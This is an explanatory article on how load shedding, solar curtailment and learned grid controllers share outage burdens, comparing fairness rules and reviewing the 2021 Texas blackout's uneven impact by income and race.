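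The blackout also removed any choice about who should lose supply, because everyone lost it. South Australia had too little inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, for load shedding to stabilise the grid before the frequency collapsed. By midnight, 80 to 90% of the load that could be restored was back, but some customers had to wait for engineers to bypass fallen lines, and the last had supply again by 11 October. The owners of the wind farms were also affected, because AEMO limited their output from 3 October until they raised the setting.

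### What designers usually assume

The cheapest plan for the three districts depended on a record of earlier outages, which most published designs for local grids do not include. De Winkel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that propose programs for cutting solar output or asking customers to use less when a local grid is congested. They looked for assumptions that affect who bears the burden and sorted them into two groups. Scope assumptions define which burden counts, for whom, over what area and for how long. Design assumptions turn that scope into a working program.

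| Assumption | Usual approach in the 52 papers | Less common approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: burden or benefit | Share out one at a time, such as energy lost | Treat energy and compensation together |
| Scope: area | Compare customers in a neighbourhood or city block | 3 papers cover a small town or large urban district |
| Scope: people | Compare owners of the same equipment | 2 papers include both producers and consumers |
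| Scope: time | Judge a single moment | 11 papers count past burdens or benefits, and 2 count expected ones |
| Design: sharing rule | Proportional shares, in 38 papers | Equal shares in 14, and protecting the worst-off customer in 3 |
| Design: grid limits | Deal with one or two kinds, often voltage | 6 papers cover voltage, lines and transformers together |
| Design: data | Live measurements | 6 papers use forecasts |
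| Design: measure of success | No standard, though 7 papers use Jain's index | 5 papers modify that index, and some use no measure |

About a third of the papers try more than one sharing rule, so those counts overlap. The review also found that designers of proportional rules based the shares on 18 different quantities, including a customer's current output, number of past requests, and record of compliance.

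Even equal shares can mean either equal cuts or equal supply. In the review's example, one household normally uses 50 kilowatt-hours and another 100, and together they must use 20 less. If each gives up 10, they are left with 40 and 90. If each receives the same amount, they get 65, which is more than the smaller household uses. A practical version would leave the smaller household at 50 and take the whole cut from the larger one, leaving it with 80.

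The measure of success raises the same difficulty. Jain's index, which comes from research on computer networks, is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² ÷ (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

where x is each customer's share and n is the number of customers. It equals 1 when all shares are equal. For the plan that takes four hours from C and two from B, the index is 0.60 if x is the hours each district lost and 0.86 if x is the hours of supply it kept. A designer could report either number. One paper in the review used another measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, and argued that a value of 0.45 might be acceptable because it is comparable to inequality in the United States. De Winkel and colleagues reply that both the measure and the comparison need a justification.

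For households, the most important gap is probably the failure to account for past curtailment. A program that treats each moment separately can select the same home every sunny afternoon, even if each decision looks reasonable on its own. Handling the grid's limits in separate programs makes this worse, because one may curtail a household to protect the voltage and another may curtail it again to protect the transformer. Comparing solar owners only with one another also hides any difference between them and households that can't afford panels. Payments for flexibility may mostly go to people who own electric cars and smart appliances. Keeping a record of past curtailment would raise its own questions, such as whether a family that used no power while on holiday has earned credit against later requests.

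The review found no link between the injustices designers said they wanted to address and the rules, measures or data they chose. De Winkel and colleagues want public officials to say which injustices matter in a given place, and engineers to check that their designs address them. Their search returned only papers that mentioned fairness, justice or non-discrimination, so other designs may well pay less attention to these matters than the 52 reviewed. The review covers published proposals, so it does not establish how often real households are disadvantaged.

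### Why the end of the line loses more

De Winkel and colleagues warn that a household's location on the local cable can lead a program to select it repeatedly. Solar panels push power back towards the transformer, which raises the voltage along the cable. Power from a house at the far end passes through more cable, so it raises the voltage at that house more.

Take an invented street with two houses, one halfway along the cable and one at the end, each exporting 5 kilowatts. Suppose each kilowatt raises the voltage by one volt for each half of the cable it passes through. The rise at the far end is then

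5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15 volts.

If the limit is 12 volts, the program has to remove 3 volts. It can do this by curtailing the far house by 1.5 kilowatts or the near house by 3 kilowatts. A program that wastes as little solar energy as possible therefore curtails only the far house every time the problem returns. Cutting both houses equally would take 1 kilowatt from each, which wastes half a kilowatt more in total.

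The objective does not include distance. The same pattern can arise without a central program, since an inverter set to reduce its output when the local voltage gets too high will do so first where the voltage is highest. In the evening, the problem is low voltage. Cars charging at the end of the line pull the voltage down furthest, so slowing those chargers is the most effective remedy. Reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern if the reward counted only total energy and voltage violations. Rules that correct the pattern usually reduce total energy somewhat.

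### When almost equal plans pay people differently

When software chooses which power stations to start the next day, there are so many combinations that the operator often has to settle for a schedule very close to the cheapest one. The difference is trivial for the grid as a whole but may matter to a particular power station.

Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, give the example of five identical plants that can each produce either 25 megawatts or nothing, at $15 per megawatt-hour. The grid needs four of them. If a more expensive plant sets the price at $25, each plant that runs makes a profit of $250 an hour and the fifth makes none. The total cost is the same whichever plant stays idle, so cost gives no basis for choosing among them.

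In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren found similar effects using real offers that 276 generating units had submitted to the New England operator. An older scheduling method produced 11 schedules, all within 1.82% of the lowest possible cost. In each, between 109 and 141 units earned a different amount than they would have under the cheapest schedule. A newer method's first workable schedule cost only about $400 more than the best one, on a total of $8.07 million, but it nearly doubled the price of electricity in one hour, from about $60 to $115 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest schedule treated two units with identical costs and limits the same way, while all five near-best schedules treated them differently.

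Operators can reduce the effect with top-up payments that guarantee each plant recovers the costs stated in its offer. In a simplified model, these payments removed almost all the differences in earnings between the newer method's schedules. In the full New England model, some units' earnings still varied by several dollars per megawatt-hour, and getting closer to the lowest cost did not reliably reduce the variation.

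Sioshansi and colleagues concluded that the problem would remain unless software could find the exact optimum, but Eldridge and colleagues later found that it depends heavily on how the operator sets prices. They added up the changes in every plant's profit and in consumers' gains, using test cases based on the PJM market with about 1,000 plants. The sum averaged 0.80% of total cost under standard pricing and 0.01% under a rule that also lets the start-up costs of idle plants influence the price.

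A better pricing rule can even out payments, but it can't give a district back the hours of supply it has lost. In the three-district example, three plans tie for second place at $680,000. The first takes five hours from C and one from B, the second takes four from C and one each from B and A, and the third takes three from C, two from B and one from A. Two training runs with different random seeds could settle on different plans, and a test that compares only total reward would score the two policies equally, even though people in A would lose no supply under the first plan and one hour under either of the others.

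### Traffic, water and fish

The same thing happens at a junction where a busy main road meets a quiet side road. Suppose a controller receives a penalty for every second that any vehicle waits, and one car arrives on the side road. Letting it through at once would hold up 12 cars on the main road for 15 seconds each, a total of 180 car-seconds. If the main road will be clear in two minutes, holding the side-road car until then adds only 120 car-seconds, so the controller makes it wait. Someone who lives on that road may face the same wait every morning. If the penalty is instead the square of each car's wait, long waits count for more, just as long outages do when the cost of an outage rises with time. One wait of 120 seconds then counts for 14,400 and 12 waits of 15 seconds count for 2,700, so the lights change immediately.

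Farms downstream of a reservoir can lose supply because of their location. A reservoir might have 100 units of water to share between farms beside it and farms downstream, where either group could use all of it and a fifth of any water sent downstream seeps away before it arrives. A controller that maximises the water reaching fields gives everything to the farms beside the reservoir, because an even split would deliver only 90 units. If the training horizon ends with the growing season, the controller is also not rewarded for leaving water in the reservoir for next year.

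In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) discuss a controller that members of the same team had earlier trained to set fishing quotas for a simulated fish population. It observes the number of fish, sets a quota and receives the harvest as its reward, regardless of who catches the fish. If the designer adds other species to the observations, the best quota changes. If the controller closes parts of the sea instead of setting a quota, the burden may fall on the boats nearest the closed areas. Chapman and colleagues point out that such a policy can benefit one group at the expense of another even when this isn't apparent from the reward function. They also describe reinforcement learning in environmental management as mostly a proposal, so these are risks of the design rather than reported harms.

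These cases differ in how much time anyone has to object. A relay sheds load in a fraction of a second and a traffic signal changes within seconds, so people can realistically examine only the rule behind the decision, beforehand or afterwards. Water managers may plan releases over days or months, and fishers have time to challenge an annual quota before the season opens.

Fast decisions are often easier to reverse than slow ones, but their consequences may not be. An operator can reconnect a district in moments, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator has stopped. A driver held at a red light loses two minutes, while a farm that misses water at the wrong time may lose the year's crop. A collapsed fish stock can take many years to recover, if it recovers at all.

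People also differ in how easily they can tell that they have lost out. Anyone notices a power cut, but a household in C can't see from its own meter that B lost only two hours and A none. Curtailment is harder to notice because the panels keep working and the owner just earns less than the weather would have allowed. The side-road driver sees the red light but doesn't know how long others wait, and a downstream farmer may blame drought for a shortage partly caused by a decision about releases. Fishers know their quota, but not what it would have been if the controller had observed something else. In each case, seeing the pattern requires comparing records from many people over a long period, and usually only the organisation running the controller has them.

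## Fairness rules and what they cost

A designer who doesn't want district C to bear every outage has to define a fair division. Engineers can choose among several formulas, many of them borrowed from welfare economics or research on computer networks. These formulas can protect different people in the same shortage.

### The main rules

Let uᵢ be what customer i gets from an allocation, whether hours of supply, energy, money or welfare in some broader sense.

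- Least total loss means maximising u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. It equalises nothing. Economists call it the utilitarian rule, and the simple reward for the three districts followed it.
- Equal shares means u₁ = u₂ = … = uₙ, at the highest level the grid allows. A designer can also apply this rule to what customers lose.
- Proportional shares means that uᵢ ÷ dᵢ is the same for everyone, where dᵢ is the size of a customer's claim, such as normal demand or solar capacity. This equalises the fraction of each claim that the customer receives.
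- Max-min means making the smallest uᵢ as large as possible. Others may have more, provided that this takes nothing from the worst-off customer.
- Leximin starts with max-min, then makes the second-smallest uᵢ as large as possible, then the third-smallest, and so on.
- Alpha-fairness means maximising the sum of uᵢ¹⁻ᵅ ÷ (1 − α) over all customers, or the sum of log uᵢ when α = 1.

The number α sets how much extra weight goes to customers who have little. When α = 0, an extra unit counts the same for everyone, which minimizes total loss. When α = 1, it counts half as much for a customer who already has twice as much. As α grows, the smallest share dominates the sum and the result approaches max-min.

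The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness, which is easy to confuse with proportional shares. Switching from a proportionally fair allocation to any other feasible one would cause percentage losses among customers that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains.

### The price of fairness

Fairness rules usually reduce the total benefit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) called this reduction the price of fairness, and de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, write it as

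price of fairness = (U − F) ÷ U

where U is the total benefit under least total loss and F is the total under the fairness rule.

If the values of lost load stay constant, six hours of full service in the three districts would be worth $1.92 million. Cutting only C for all six hours leaves $1.68 million, which is U. Cutting each district for two hours leaves $1.28 million, so the price of fairness is 23.8%. Cutting B and C for three hours each and A not at all leaves $1.56 million, which lowers the price to 7.1%.

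The table adds other rules and is based on the assumption that the operator can switch districts at any moment. For alpha-fairness and leximin, uᵢ is the money value of the supply a district receives.

| Rule | Hours off in A | In B | In C | Value delivered | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total loss (α = 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | $1.68 million | 0% |
| Alpha-fairness, α = ½ | 0 | 2 | 4 | $1.60 million | 4.8% |
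| B and C share equally | 0 | 3 | 3 | $1.56 million | 7.1% |
| Equal money losses | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 | $1.50 million | 10.9% |
| Equal hours (also α = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | $1.28 million | 23.8% |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | $1.04 million | 38.3% |
| Leximin | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0 | $0.93 million | 44.9% |

Even with full supply, C receives only $240,000 worth of electricity, so max-min never cuts it. Max-min doesn't determine how long to cut B, because B could lose anything from 1.2 to 3 hours without falling below C. Leximin determines this by giving A and B equal value. A designer could truthfully say that either leximin or minimizing the largest loss protects the worst-off district, but minimizing the largest loss equalizes money losses and leaves C without power for longer than A and B combined.

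The percentage also depends on the baseline. The two-hours-each rule costs $400,000 more than cutting only C. That is 23.8% of the value delivered during the shortage, but only 5.4% of the value delivered over the whole day. It is also a 167% increase in outage losses, from $240,000 to $640,000. A published price of fairness therefore means little unless its baseline is stated. According to de Carvalho and colleagues, few studies of local grids publish a price of fairness at all.

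### Equal hours and unequal energy

The three districts use the same amount of power, so giving them equal hours also gives them equal energy. Households' needs differ more. *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026) gives the example of three households that need 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts from a supply of 5. Any two of them can have power at once. If the three possible pairs take equal turns, every household has power for two thirds of the time, but on average they receive 0.67, 1.33 and 2 kilowatts.

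To even out the energy, the operator can leave the smallest household on all the time, the middle one on 60% of the time and the largest on 40% of the time. The averages are then 1, 1.2 and 1.2 kilowatts, but the household with the largest need has no power for more than half the day. The total supplied also falls, from 4 kilowatts to 3.4. Ignoring fairness and leaving the two larger households on all the time would use all 5 kilowatts.

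Baghel and colleagues consider equal time unfair to the smallest household. This is debatable, since that household receives the same fraction of what it needs as the others do.

Finding the longest connection time that every household can have equally is a packing problem. The supply is the size of a bin, the households' demands are the items, and each bin holds a group that can have power at the same time. With a supply of 3 and demands of 2, 1 and 1, ordinary bin packing puts each household in one of two groups, so each has power half the time. If each household can appear in two of three groups, each has power two thirds of the time. In k-times bin packing, each household appears in k of q groups and has power for k/q of the time. The paper proves that some finite k, which depends only on the number of households, always achieves the best equal time. No such k exists for equal energy.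 On demand data from 367 Nigerian households, the method equalised connection time better than earlier methods.

Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025), in *Fairly Wired*, aim for leximin while accounting for how households are wired together. A household can have power only if every household between it and the power station does too. Suppose three households need 2 kilowatts each from a supply of 4, and the second is connected through the first. The leximin plan keeps the first on all the time and gives the other two power half the time each. The first household gains from its position on the line, and no fairness rule can transfer its extra time to the others.

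Even if the wires are ignored, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Just deciding whether everyone can have power half the time is as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. The researchers give a method for networks that branch like a tree, as many local grids do. It comes as close to leximin as the operator wants, and its computing time grows at a manageable rate.

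Both papers treat a partly met demand as worthless. This assumption suits a washing machine, or a circuit that an operator can only switch on or off, but not car charging or solar output, which a controller can turn down gradually.

### When nobody can compare the losses

Adding up losses assumes that a unit of loss means the same to everyone, and an operator rarely knows whether this is true of households. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the designer should therefore choose a rule that requires only comparisons between customers that the operator can defend. Minimising total loss requires a common unit of loss. Max-min requires only a judgement about who is worse off, not by how much. Proportional fairness doesn't require a common scale for customers' gains, but it does need a benchmark, such as no service, from which to measure each customer's gain.

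In the three-district example, α = 1 gives each district equal hours whatever the values are, because the logarithm of (value per hour × hours of supply) is log(value) + log(hours), and log(value) doesn't depend on how the hours are divided. The operator can therefore ignore the dollar figures, but if they are right, doing so costs 23.8%.

Hall and colleagues also require that a fairness rule never prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. Some popular measures of equality fail this test. If one plan places burdens of 1 and 2 on two customers, and another places a burden of 3 on each, both the Gini coefficient and Jain's index favour the second plan because it is equal. A controller that only minimised inequality could waste power to make outcomes equal.

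Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply this approach to rooftop solar. They show that four existing curtailment rules are versions of one formula:

(permitted output − fallback) ÷ (upper reference − fallback) = the same fraction for every household

Each household has a fallback, which is what it can keep regardless of the others, and an upper reference, which is what it could claim if it didn't have to share the grid. The operator gives every household its fallback plus the same fraction of the gap between the two, and makes that fraction as large as the grid allows.

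Suppose two houses each use 2 kilowatts. The first house's solar panels could produce 10 kilowatts and the second's could produce 4, but the street can export only 5 kilowatts in total.

| Rule | Fallback | Upper reference | First house exports | Second house exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of possible output | Nothing | Full output | 4.4 kW | 0.6 kW |
| Same share of possible exports | Own use | Full output | 4 kW | 1 kW |
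| Same export cap | Own use | Own use plus a common allowance | 3 kW | 2 kW |
| Same cut | Full output minus a common amount | Full output | 5.5 kW | None, and it buys 0.5 kW |

Under the last rule, the second house has to buy electricity while its panels are held back. Matt and colleagues simulated the rules over one day in a model of a Swiss neighbourhood with five solar households. The rule that minimizes total curtailment curtailed some households much more than others, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. Proportional fairness applied to exports did the same, so it can leave the end-of-the-line problem in place.

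The researchers also prefer their formula because, under proportional fairness, a grid upgrade meant to help one household can leave that household with a smaller allowance, which would discourage investment. Their formula avoids this problem, but it still requires comparing people. Someone has to decide whether a household is entitled to use its own solar power first, and that decision is now part of the fallback, where outsiders can find and dispute it.

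### Unequal need

Equal outage hours treat a home with a ventilator like an empty one. The simplest response is a strict order of priority. Aghajan, Jimenez-Aparicio and colleagues (2024) describe such a method in *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks*. It gives every load a "criticality" between 0 and 1 and disconnects the least critical loads first until the grid has shed enough. They designed it for regions that share only limited information and tested it on a model of the Quebec grid.

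Cutting loads in strict order of criticality can shed more than necessary when loads tie. In one example from Aghajan and colleagues, loads of 1, 2, 2 and 3 units have criticalities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the grid must shed 3 units. Disconnecting the first load and one of the tied loads would be enough, but the regions agree only on a cut-off value, so all three are disconnected and the grid sheds 5 units. A strict order also disconnects the same people first in every shortage, unless their criticality rises as they lose more hours of power. Aghajan and colleagues note that criticality may change during a long outage.

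In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) try to combine equal treatment with need when repair crews and power are both scarce after a disaster. Their program first uses alpha-fairness to find a plan that gives communities similar fractions of their demand. It then reduces the worst shortfall, weighted by each community's social vulnerability score, while guaranteeing every community a set fraction of what it had under the first plan. This guarantee limits how much other communities can lose when vulnerable ones get priority, which is a common worry about such rules.

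The test used a standard 33-point model of a local grid over 24 hours, with made-up vulnerability scores. Some plans achieved the best possible result on both kinds of fairness and cost less than the initial equal-treatment plan. If damage had cut off an area, though, only an earlier repair could help, because the program had no way to send power there.

In the same tests, a strong emphasis on equality sometimes reduced efficiency less than a moderate one. In the three districts, by contrast, the efficiency loss rises steadily with α, because the rule and the loss are both based on the money value of supply. Mao and colleagues measured fairness by the fraction of demand served in each place but efficiency by the total amount served, and demand differed between places. An operator therefore can't assume that a moderate emphasis on equality will reduce efficiency less than a strong one.

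### Misreported need

Any rule that depends on need gives people a reason to misstate their need. Under least total loss, a district gains by exaggerating the value of its supply, as C's program did when it reported $9,000 per megawatt-hour. Leximin on money value reverses the incentive. It protects C because supply there is worth so little, which gives A a reason to report a low value. Under proportional fairness, neither lie changes the hours, because the values drop out of the calculation.

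That protection covers only the scale of a customer's losses. A rule that shares power in proportion to declared demand still rewards anyone who declares too much. Hartman and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the demand figures don't come from the households. Hall and colleagues recommend using measured quantities that customers can't misreport. For solar households, they show that metered exports are enough for proportional fairness in their model, if the benchmark is no exports and every household still exports something.

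Meter readings don't always show how much electricity a household needs. A household that knows its future share depends on past consumption can use more electricity while the operator sets the baseline. A medical need may also leave little trace in the readings, because a ventilator uses far less power than an electric car.

### Whether fairness can pay for itself

A virtual power plant is a company or program that coordinates many customers' batteries, cars and appliances and sells their combined flexibility to the grid. Customers get paid when they are called on, so being called on is mostly a benefit. A company that maximises immediate profit keeps calling on the households that cost it least.

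In *Fairness as an Investment*, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that spreading the calls can raise profit in the long run. In their model, the more a household has taken part recently, the more energy it has to offer next time, with diminishing returns. Its availability is 1 − e^(−6S), where S is a running average of recent participation. Raising S from 0 to 0.1 adds about 45 percentage points of availability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only about 2. Moving some calls from busy households to neglected ones therefore increases the total energy available for later events, when prices may be high.

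In a simulation of 257 Norwegian households over 225 events, moderate fairness raised long-run profit, while strict equality could reduce it below what the company would have earned without any fairness rule. The gain was smaller when past participation had a weaker effect, and when that effect was low, strong fairness lost money.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. Chen and Xu multiplied real wholesale prices by about 40, because the real prices were well below what the households needed to take part. They estimated the steepness of the availability curve from about 54 households. Part of the evidence that participation encourages further participation is that households with a stronger record respond more, but keen households would show that pattern even if being called on had no effect on them. The simulation shows how fairness could pay for itself, but the study doesn't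 demonstrate this at a real company.

The choice of what to equalise matters in this business too. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same Norwegian experiment to compare equal energy, equal prices and equal net benefit for each customer. The figures below are for full enforcement of each rule, with the company collecting 80% of customers' normal demand.

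| What the rule equalises | Change in customers' total benefit | Change in company profit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy provided | +11.91% | −0.69% |
| Price paid per unit | +29.42% | −2.32% |
| Net benefit | +50.47% | −6.45% |

Enforcing all three fairness rules at once would reduce profit to zero. In a simpler model with two types of customer, equal prices never helped the less flexible customers and sometimes excluded them. A regulator who required the same price for everyone could therefore raise customers' total benefit without helping those the rule was probably meant for.

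### Building a rule into a learned controller

The obvious place for a fairness rule in reinforcement learning (RL) is the reward function. In the three districts, the designer could subtract w dollars for every hour by which the longest outage exceeds the shortest. If w is below $40,000, the best policy still cuts power only to C. Between $40,000 and about $93,000, it cuts power to B and C for three hours each, and above that it cuts power to all three districts for two hours each. A small change in w can move hours of outage from one district to another, and the designer can't determine the right value from the grid itself.

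Tests of this approach on power grids appear to be rare. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024), RL controllers adjusted solar inverters on a simulated local network, and every version solved the voltage problems. When the reward penalised only voltage deviations, curtailment was fairly even, probably because there was so much of it. A penalty on large adjustments reduced curtailment but made it less even most of the time. Adding a fairness term spread it across all customers again but increased total curtailment.

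*Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (Kinnarkar and Arief, 2025) describes a program that plans new power stations and receives a lower reward when low-income residents are undersupplied. On invented data for eight cities, the planning algorithms left 470,000 to 540,000 low-income people short of power, compared with 580,000 when the program chose at random. A hand-written rule left 200,000 short and earned the highest reward, so the reward favoured the fairer plan but the algorithms failed to find it. The study did not test a controller that disconnects customers in a shortage.

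With a constraint, the designer forbids gaps above a certain size instead of choosing a weight. But constrained RL usually enforces its limits only on average, so a policy that must give B and C the same average outage could cut off C for all six hours one day and B for all six the next. A limit that applies at every step may be impossible to meet, for instance when a fault leaves only one district that the operator can usefully disconnect.

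An operator can also satisfy a limit on inequality by serving nobody, as Chen and Xu point out. They propose requiring the same total service as without the fairness rule, and relaxing the limit only as far as needed to provide it. In their model, this never earned less than strict enforcement and left the measured inequality almost unchanged.

The controller has to remember past allocations because fairness at each moment can conflict with fairness over time. Hall and colleagues imagine a burden that falls on two people twice. Each time, either one person bears 10 units alone or both bear 8. Applying max-min to each round splits the burden both times, so each person bears 16 in total. Applying it to the totals lets them take turns, so each bears 10. Tossing a coin in each round also gives each person an expected burden of 10, but half the time one person bears both burdens. To alternate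 between them, the controller has to know who went first, as in the three districts.

Common RL methods such as Q-learning rely on the objective being a sum of step-by-step rewards. Max-min fairness over a week's totals isn't such a sum, so these methods don't apply directly. Adding each customer's running total to the state and scoring fairness at the end makes them usable, but the state then grows by one number per customer, which makes training harder on a large network.

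Hall and colleagues simulated a bus operator sharing spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week, using a method that assumes full knowledge of how demand varies. When city demand was unexpectedly high every day, policies that equalised only the expected totals left a large gap between the two areas. A policy that tracked what each area had actually received made the gap much smaller.

Planning to compensate people later is riskier. In another of their simulations, a controller managed household batteries behind a line with reduced capacity. It planned several hours ahead, carried out only the first step, and then planned again. Under max-min, each plan spread the burden over all the households, but the controller kept replacing the later steps that would have done this. Compared with least total loss, max-min put an even larger burden on the household with the largest load behind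 the line and raised total cost by 13%. Proportional fairness raised total cost by 4%. The search-based grid controllers described earlier also carry out only the first step of each plan, so they could have the same problem if designers gave them a fairness goal.

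## Who is cut off under existing rules

A learned controller that kept cutting off the same district could still be fairer than the relays and rotas that grid operators use now. To judge whether it is, a regulator would need to know who loses power today. The best-studied case is the Texas blackout of February 2021, when a planned rotation of short outages turned into cuts that lasted days.

### Why the Texas rota stopped rotating

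Power stations began failing in extreme cold on the night of 14 February 2021. At 1:20 the next morning, ERCOT ordered local utilities to shed 1,000 megawatts. By 7 p.m. the order had grown to 20,000 megawatts, and load shedding continued for nearly three days, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

Each utility had to cut its share by switching off whole circuits in turn, while sparing those that supplied hospitals and other critical sites. The original plan was for 45-minute outages (The Texas Tribune, 2021). Oncor, which serves Dallas and much of West Texas, meant to rotate outages every 15 to 30 minutes, but its chief executive said this "quickly became impossible" (The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts*, 2021). More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to the final federal report, quoted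 in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

Most of the failure came from a shortage of circuits to rotate. At the worst point, utilities had to switch off circuits that made up 28% of ERCOT's peak load. They also had to leave on another 25%, whose relays were set to trip if the frequency collapsed. If critical circuits made up a further 20%, only 55% would be available to rotate, and about half of those would have to be off at any moment. If critical circuits made up 47%, every other available circuit would have to stay off the whole time. Operators ended up cutting some of the relay circuits by hand, which left the grid with less protection against a collapse.

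Austin's city-owned utility, Austin Energy, told the city council that it could not rotate the outages to other circuits without endangering hospitals and public safety facilities, according to the Austin Monitor. The local radio station KUT (2021) reported that neighbourhoods on circuits the utility deemed critical never lost power, while others went without it for days.

A circuit can serve hundreds of customers, so exempting a hospital from blackouts also protects every other customer on its circuit. In an interview for *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021), energy consultant Alison Silverstein described these customers as "essentially freeloading". The circuits without exemptions have to shed more power to compensate.

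### The gas sites missing from the list

Texas power stations depend heavily on natural gas, and many of the sites that produce and process gas run on electricity. Cutting power to a gas site can therefore reduce the supply of electricity and force further cuts. A site could avoid this by applying to its electricity utility for critical status, but gas companies didn't have to apply, and some told legislators afterwards that they hadn't known about the application form.

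| Utility | Critical gas sites known before the storm | Known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oncor | 35 | 795 |
| AEP Texas | 11 | 171 |
| Texas-New Mexico Power | 2 | 177 |

*Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* reports that Oncor added 168 sites to its list of critical sites during the storm, while the chair of the state's utility commission was calling its chief executive about particular sites that needed power. Each time a utility reconnected a site, it had to cut an equal amount of load elsewhere.

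Accounts differ on how much the missing forms mattered. The chair of the state's oil and gas regulator told legislators that operators could have avoided any problems with frozen equipment if the gas sites had kept their power. The federal inquiry suggests the forms mattered less. FERC found that load shedding was partly responsible for the fall in gas production, but 60% of the generating units that ran short of gas had already had problems by 14 February, before any utility shed load. Freezing equipment at the power stations caused 44% of generation failures, more than any other single cause. The inquiry couldn't determine how many gas sites lost power because of the cuts, partly because the storm was also bringing down lines and partly because nobody had a full list of the sites.

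### Income and race in Texas

Skibell and Lee obtained Austin Energy's outage figures by ZIP code for the morning of 16 February, the peak of the crisis in the city. Across Austin, 43% of customers had no power. In two East Austin ZIP codes that have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents, 62% to 77% had none, compared with 8% downtown. But some areas, including wealthy suburbs on the edge of the city, lost 89% to 100% of their supply. Across the whole service area, Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages.

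The utility said some areas were cut off because they have no critical sites. Local leaders replied that the lack of such sites is itself a result of segregation, which the city formalised in a 1928 plan that created a "Negro District" east of downtown. Both could be right, since a neutral exemption can reproduce an old decision about where to build hospitals and fire stations. But a lack of critical sites doesn't fully explain the cutoffs, because some ZIP codes with hospitals still had more than half their customers cut off.

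A statewide study used satellite images instead of utility records. Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions*, compared the brightness of each populated patch of Texas, about 450 metres across, on the four storm nights with its usual brightness over the previous year:

z = (brightness during the storm − usual brightness) ÷ usual variation from night to night

The study corrected for cloud, moonlight and snow, and counted a patch as blacked out if z was below −1.6, the threshold that best matched county outage reports. The results agreed closely with Austin Energy's figures. In Houston, where a company had voltage sensors, the method found about 73% of the areas with outages.

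In the areas with the smallest minority populations, 18% to 19% of people lost power, compared with 33% in the areas with the largest. The simple averages barely varied with income, staying between 22% and 24%. Shah et al. then ran a regression that accounted for county, snow and several other factors. The odds of an outage (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) rose by about 1% for each extra percentage point of minority population, so going from 10% to 90% would roughly double them. The odds also rose by 7.8% for every extra $10,000 of household income. A more complex version of the model put the highest risk, 70% to 80%, in wealthy areas with large minority populations, against 30% to 35% in the wealthiest white areas. Both figures are far above the simple averages, so they deserve some caution.

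In 2021, UMass Amherst reported a much larger gap from an earlier version of this research, with an 11% chance of an outage in predominantly white areas and a 47% chance in areas with a high minority share. The published estimate, that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power, is the better one to use.

Shah et al. also tested the explanation based on critical sites. Having a critical site in a neighbourhood reduced the odds of an outage by about 16%, which is too little to account for the racial gap. The test is weak, however, because circuits don't follow census boundaries. A hospital may share its circuit with homes in the next neighbourhood and not with those across the street. In poor and middle-income parts of Texas, predominantly white areas have more than four times as many critical sites per person as areas with larger minority populations, according to the early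 version of the paper that The Rockefeller Foundation published.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) could not obtain detailed outage records for Harris County, which includes Houston, so *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* uses mobile phone activity instead. Phone activity falls when batteries run down, home internet fails or people leave. In 106 of the county's 786 census tracts, it almost disappeared. The median household income in those tracts was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county, and the median Black share of the population was 20%, compared with 12%. Recovery took longer in tracts with a large Hispanic population, but that difference was only weakly significant, and recovery times did not differ significantly by income. One tract that was 94% Hispanic, with a median income of about $32,000, showed no drop in activity.

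In *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) compared Harris County's managed outages with the outages Hurricane Ida caused in Louisiana later in 2021. The managed outages scored between 3% and 19% higher on their index of inequality. That would be important because people choose where to shed load, unlike where a hurricane lands. But the team measured the Texas outages through phone activity and the Louisiana ones from a power company's website, and used different kinds of area for each, so part of the gap may come from the data.

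| Study | Place and measure | Income | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skibell and Lee | Austin, utility records for one morning | No significant link | Two historically Black and Latino areas lost far more than downtown |
| Shah et al. | Texas, night lights | No clear link in simple averages; higher risk with higher income in the regression | Higher risk in areas with larger minority populations |
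| Lee and colleagues | Harris County, phone activity | Larger drops in low-income areas | Slower recovery in Hispanic areas, weakly significant |
| Coleman and colleagues | Harris County, phone activity | Longer outages in low-income areas, in extreme cases | Longer outages in Hispanic areas, in extreme cases |

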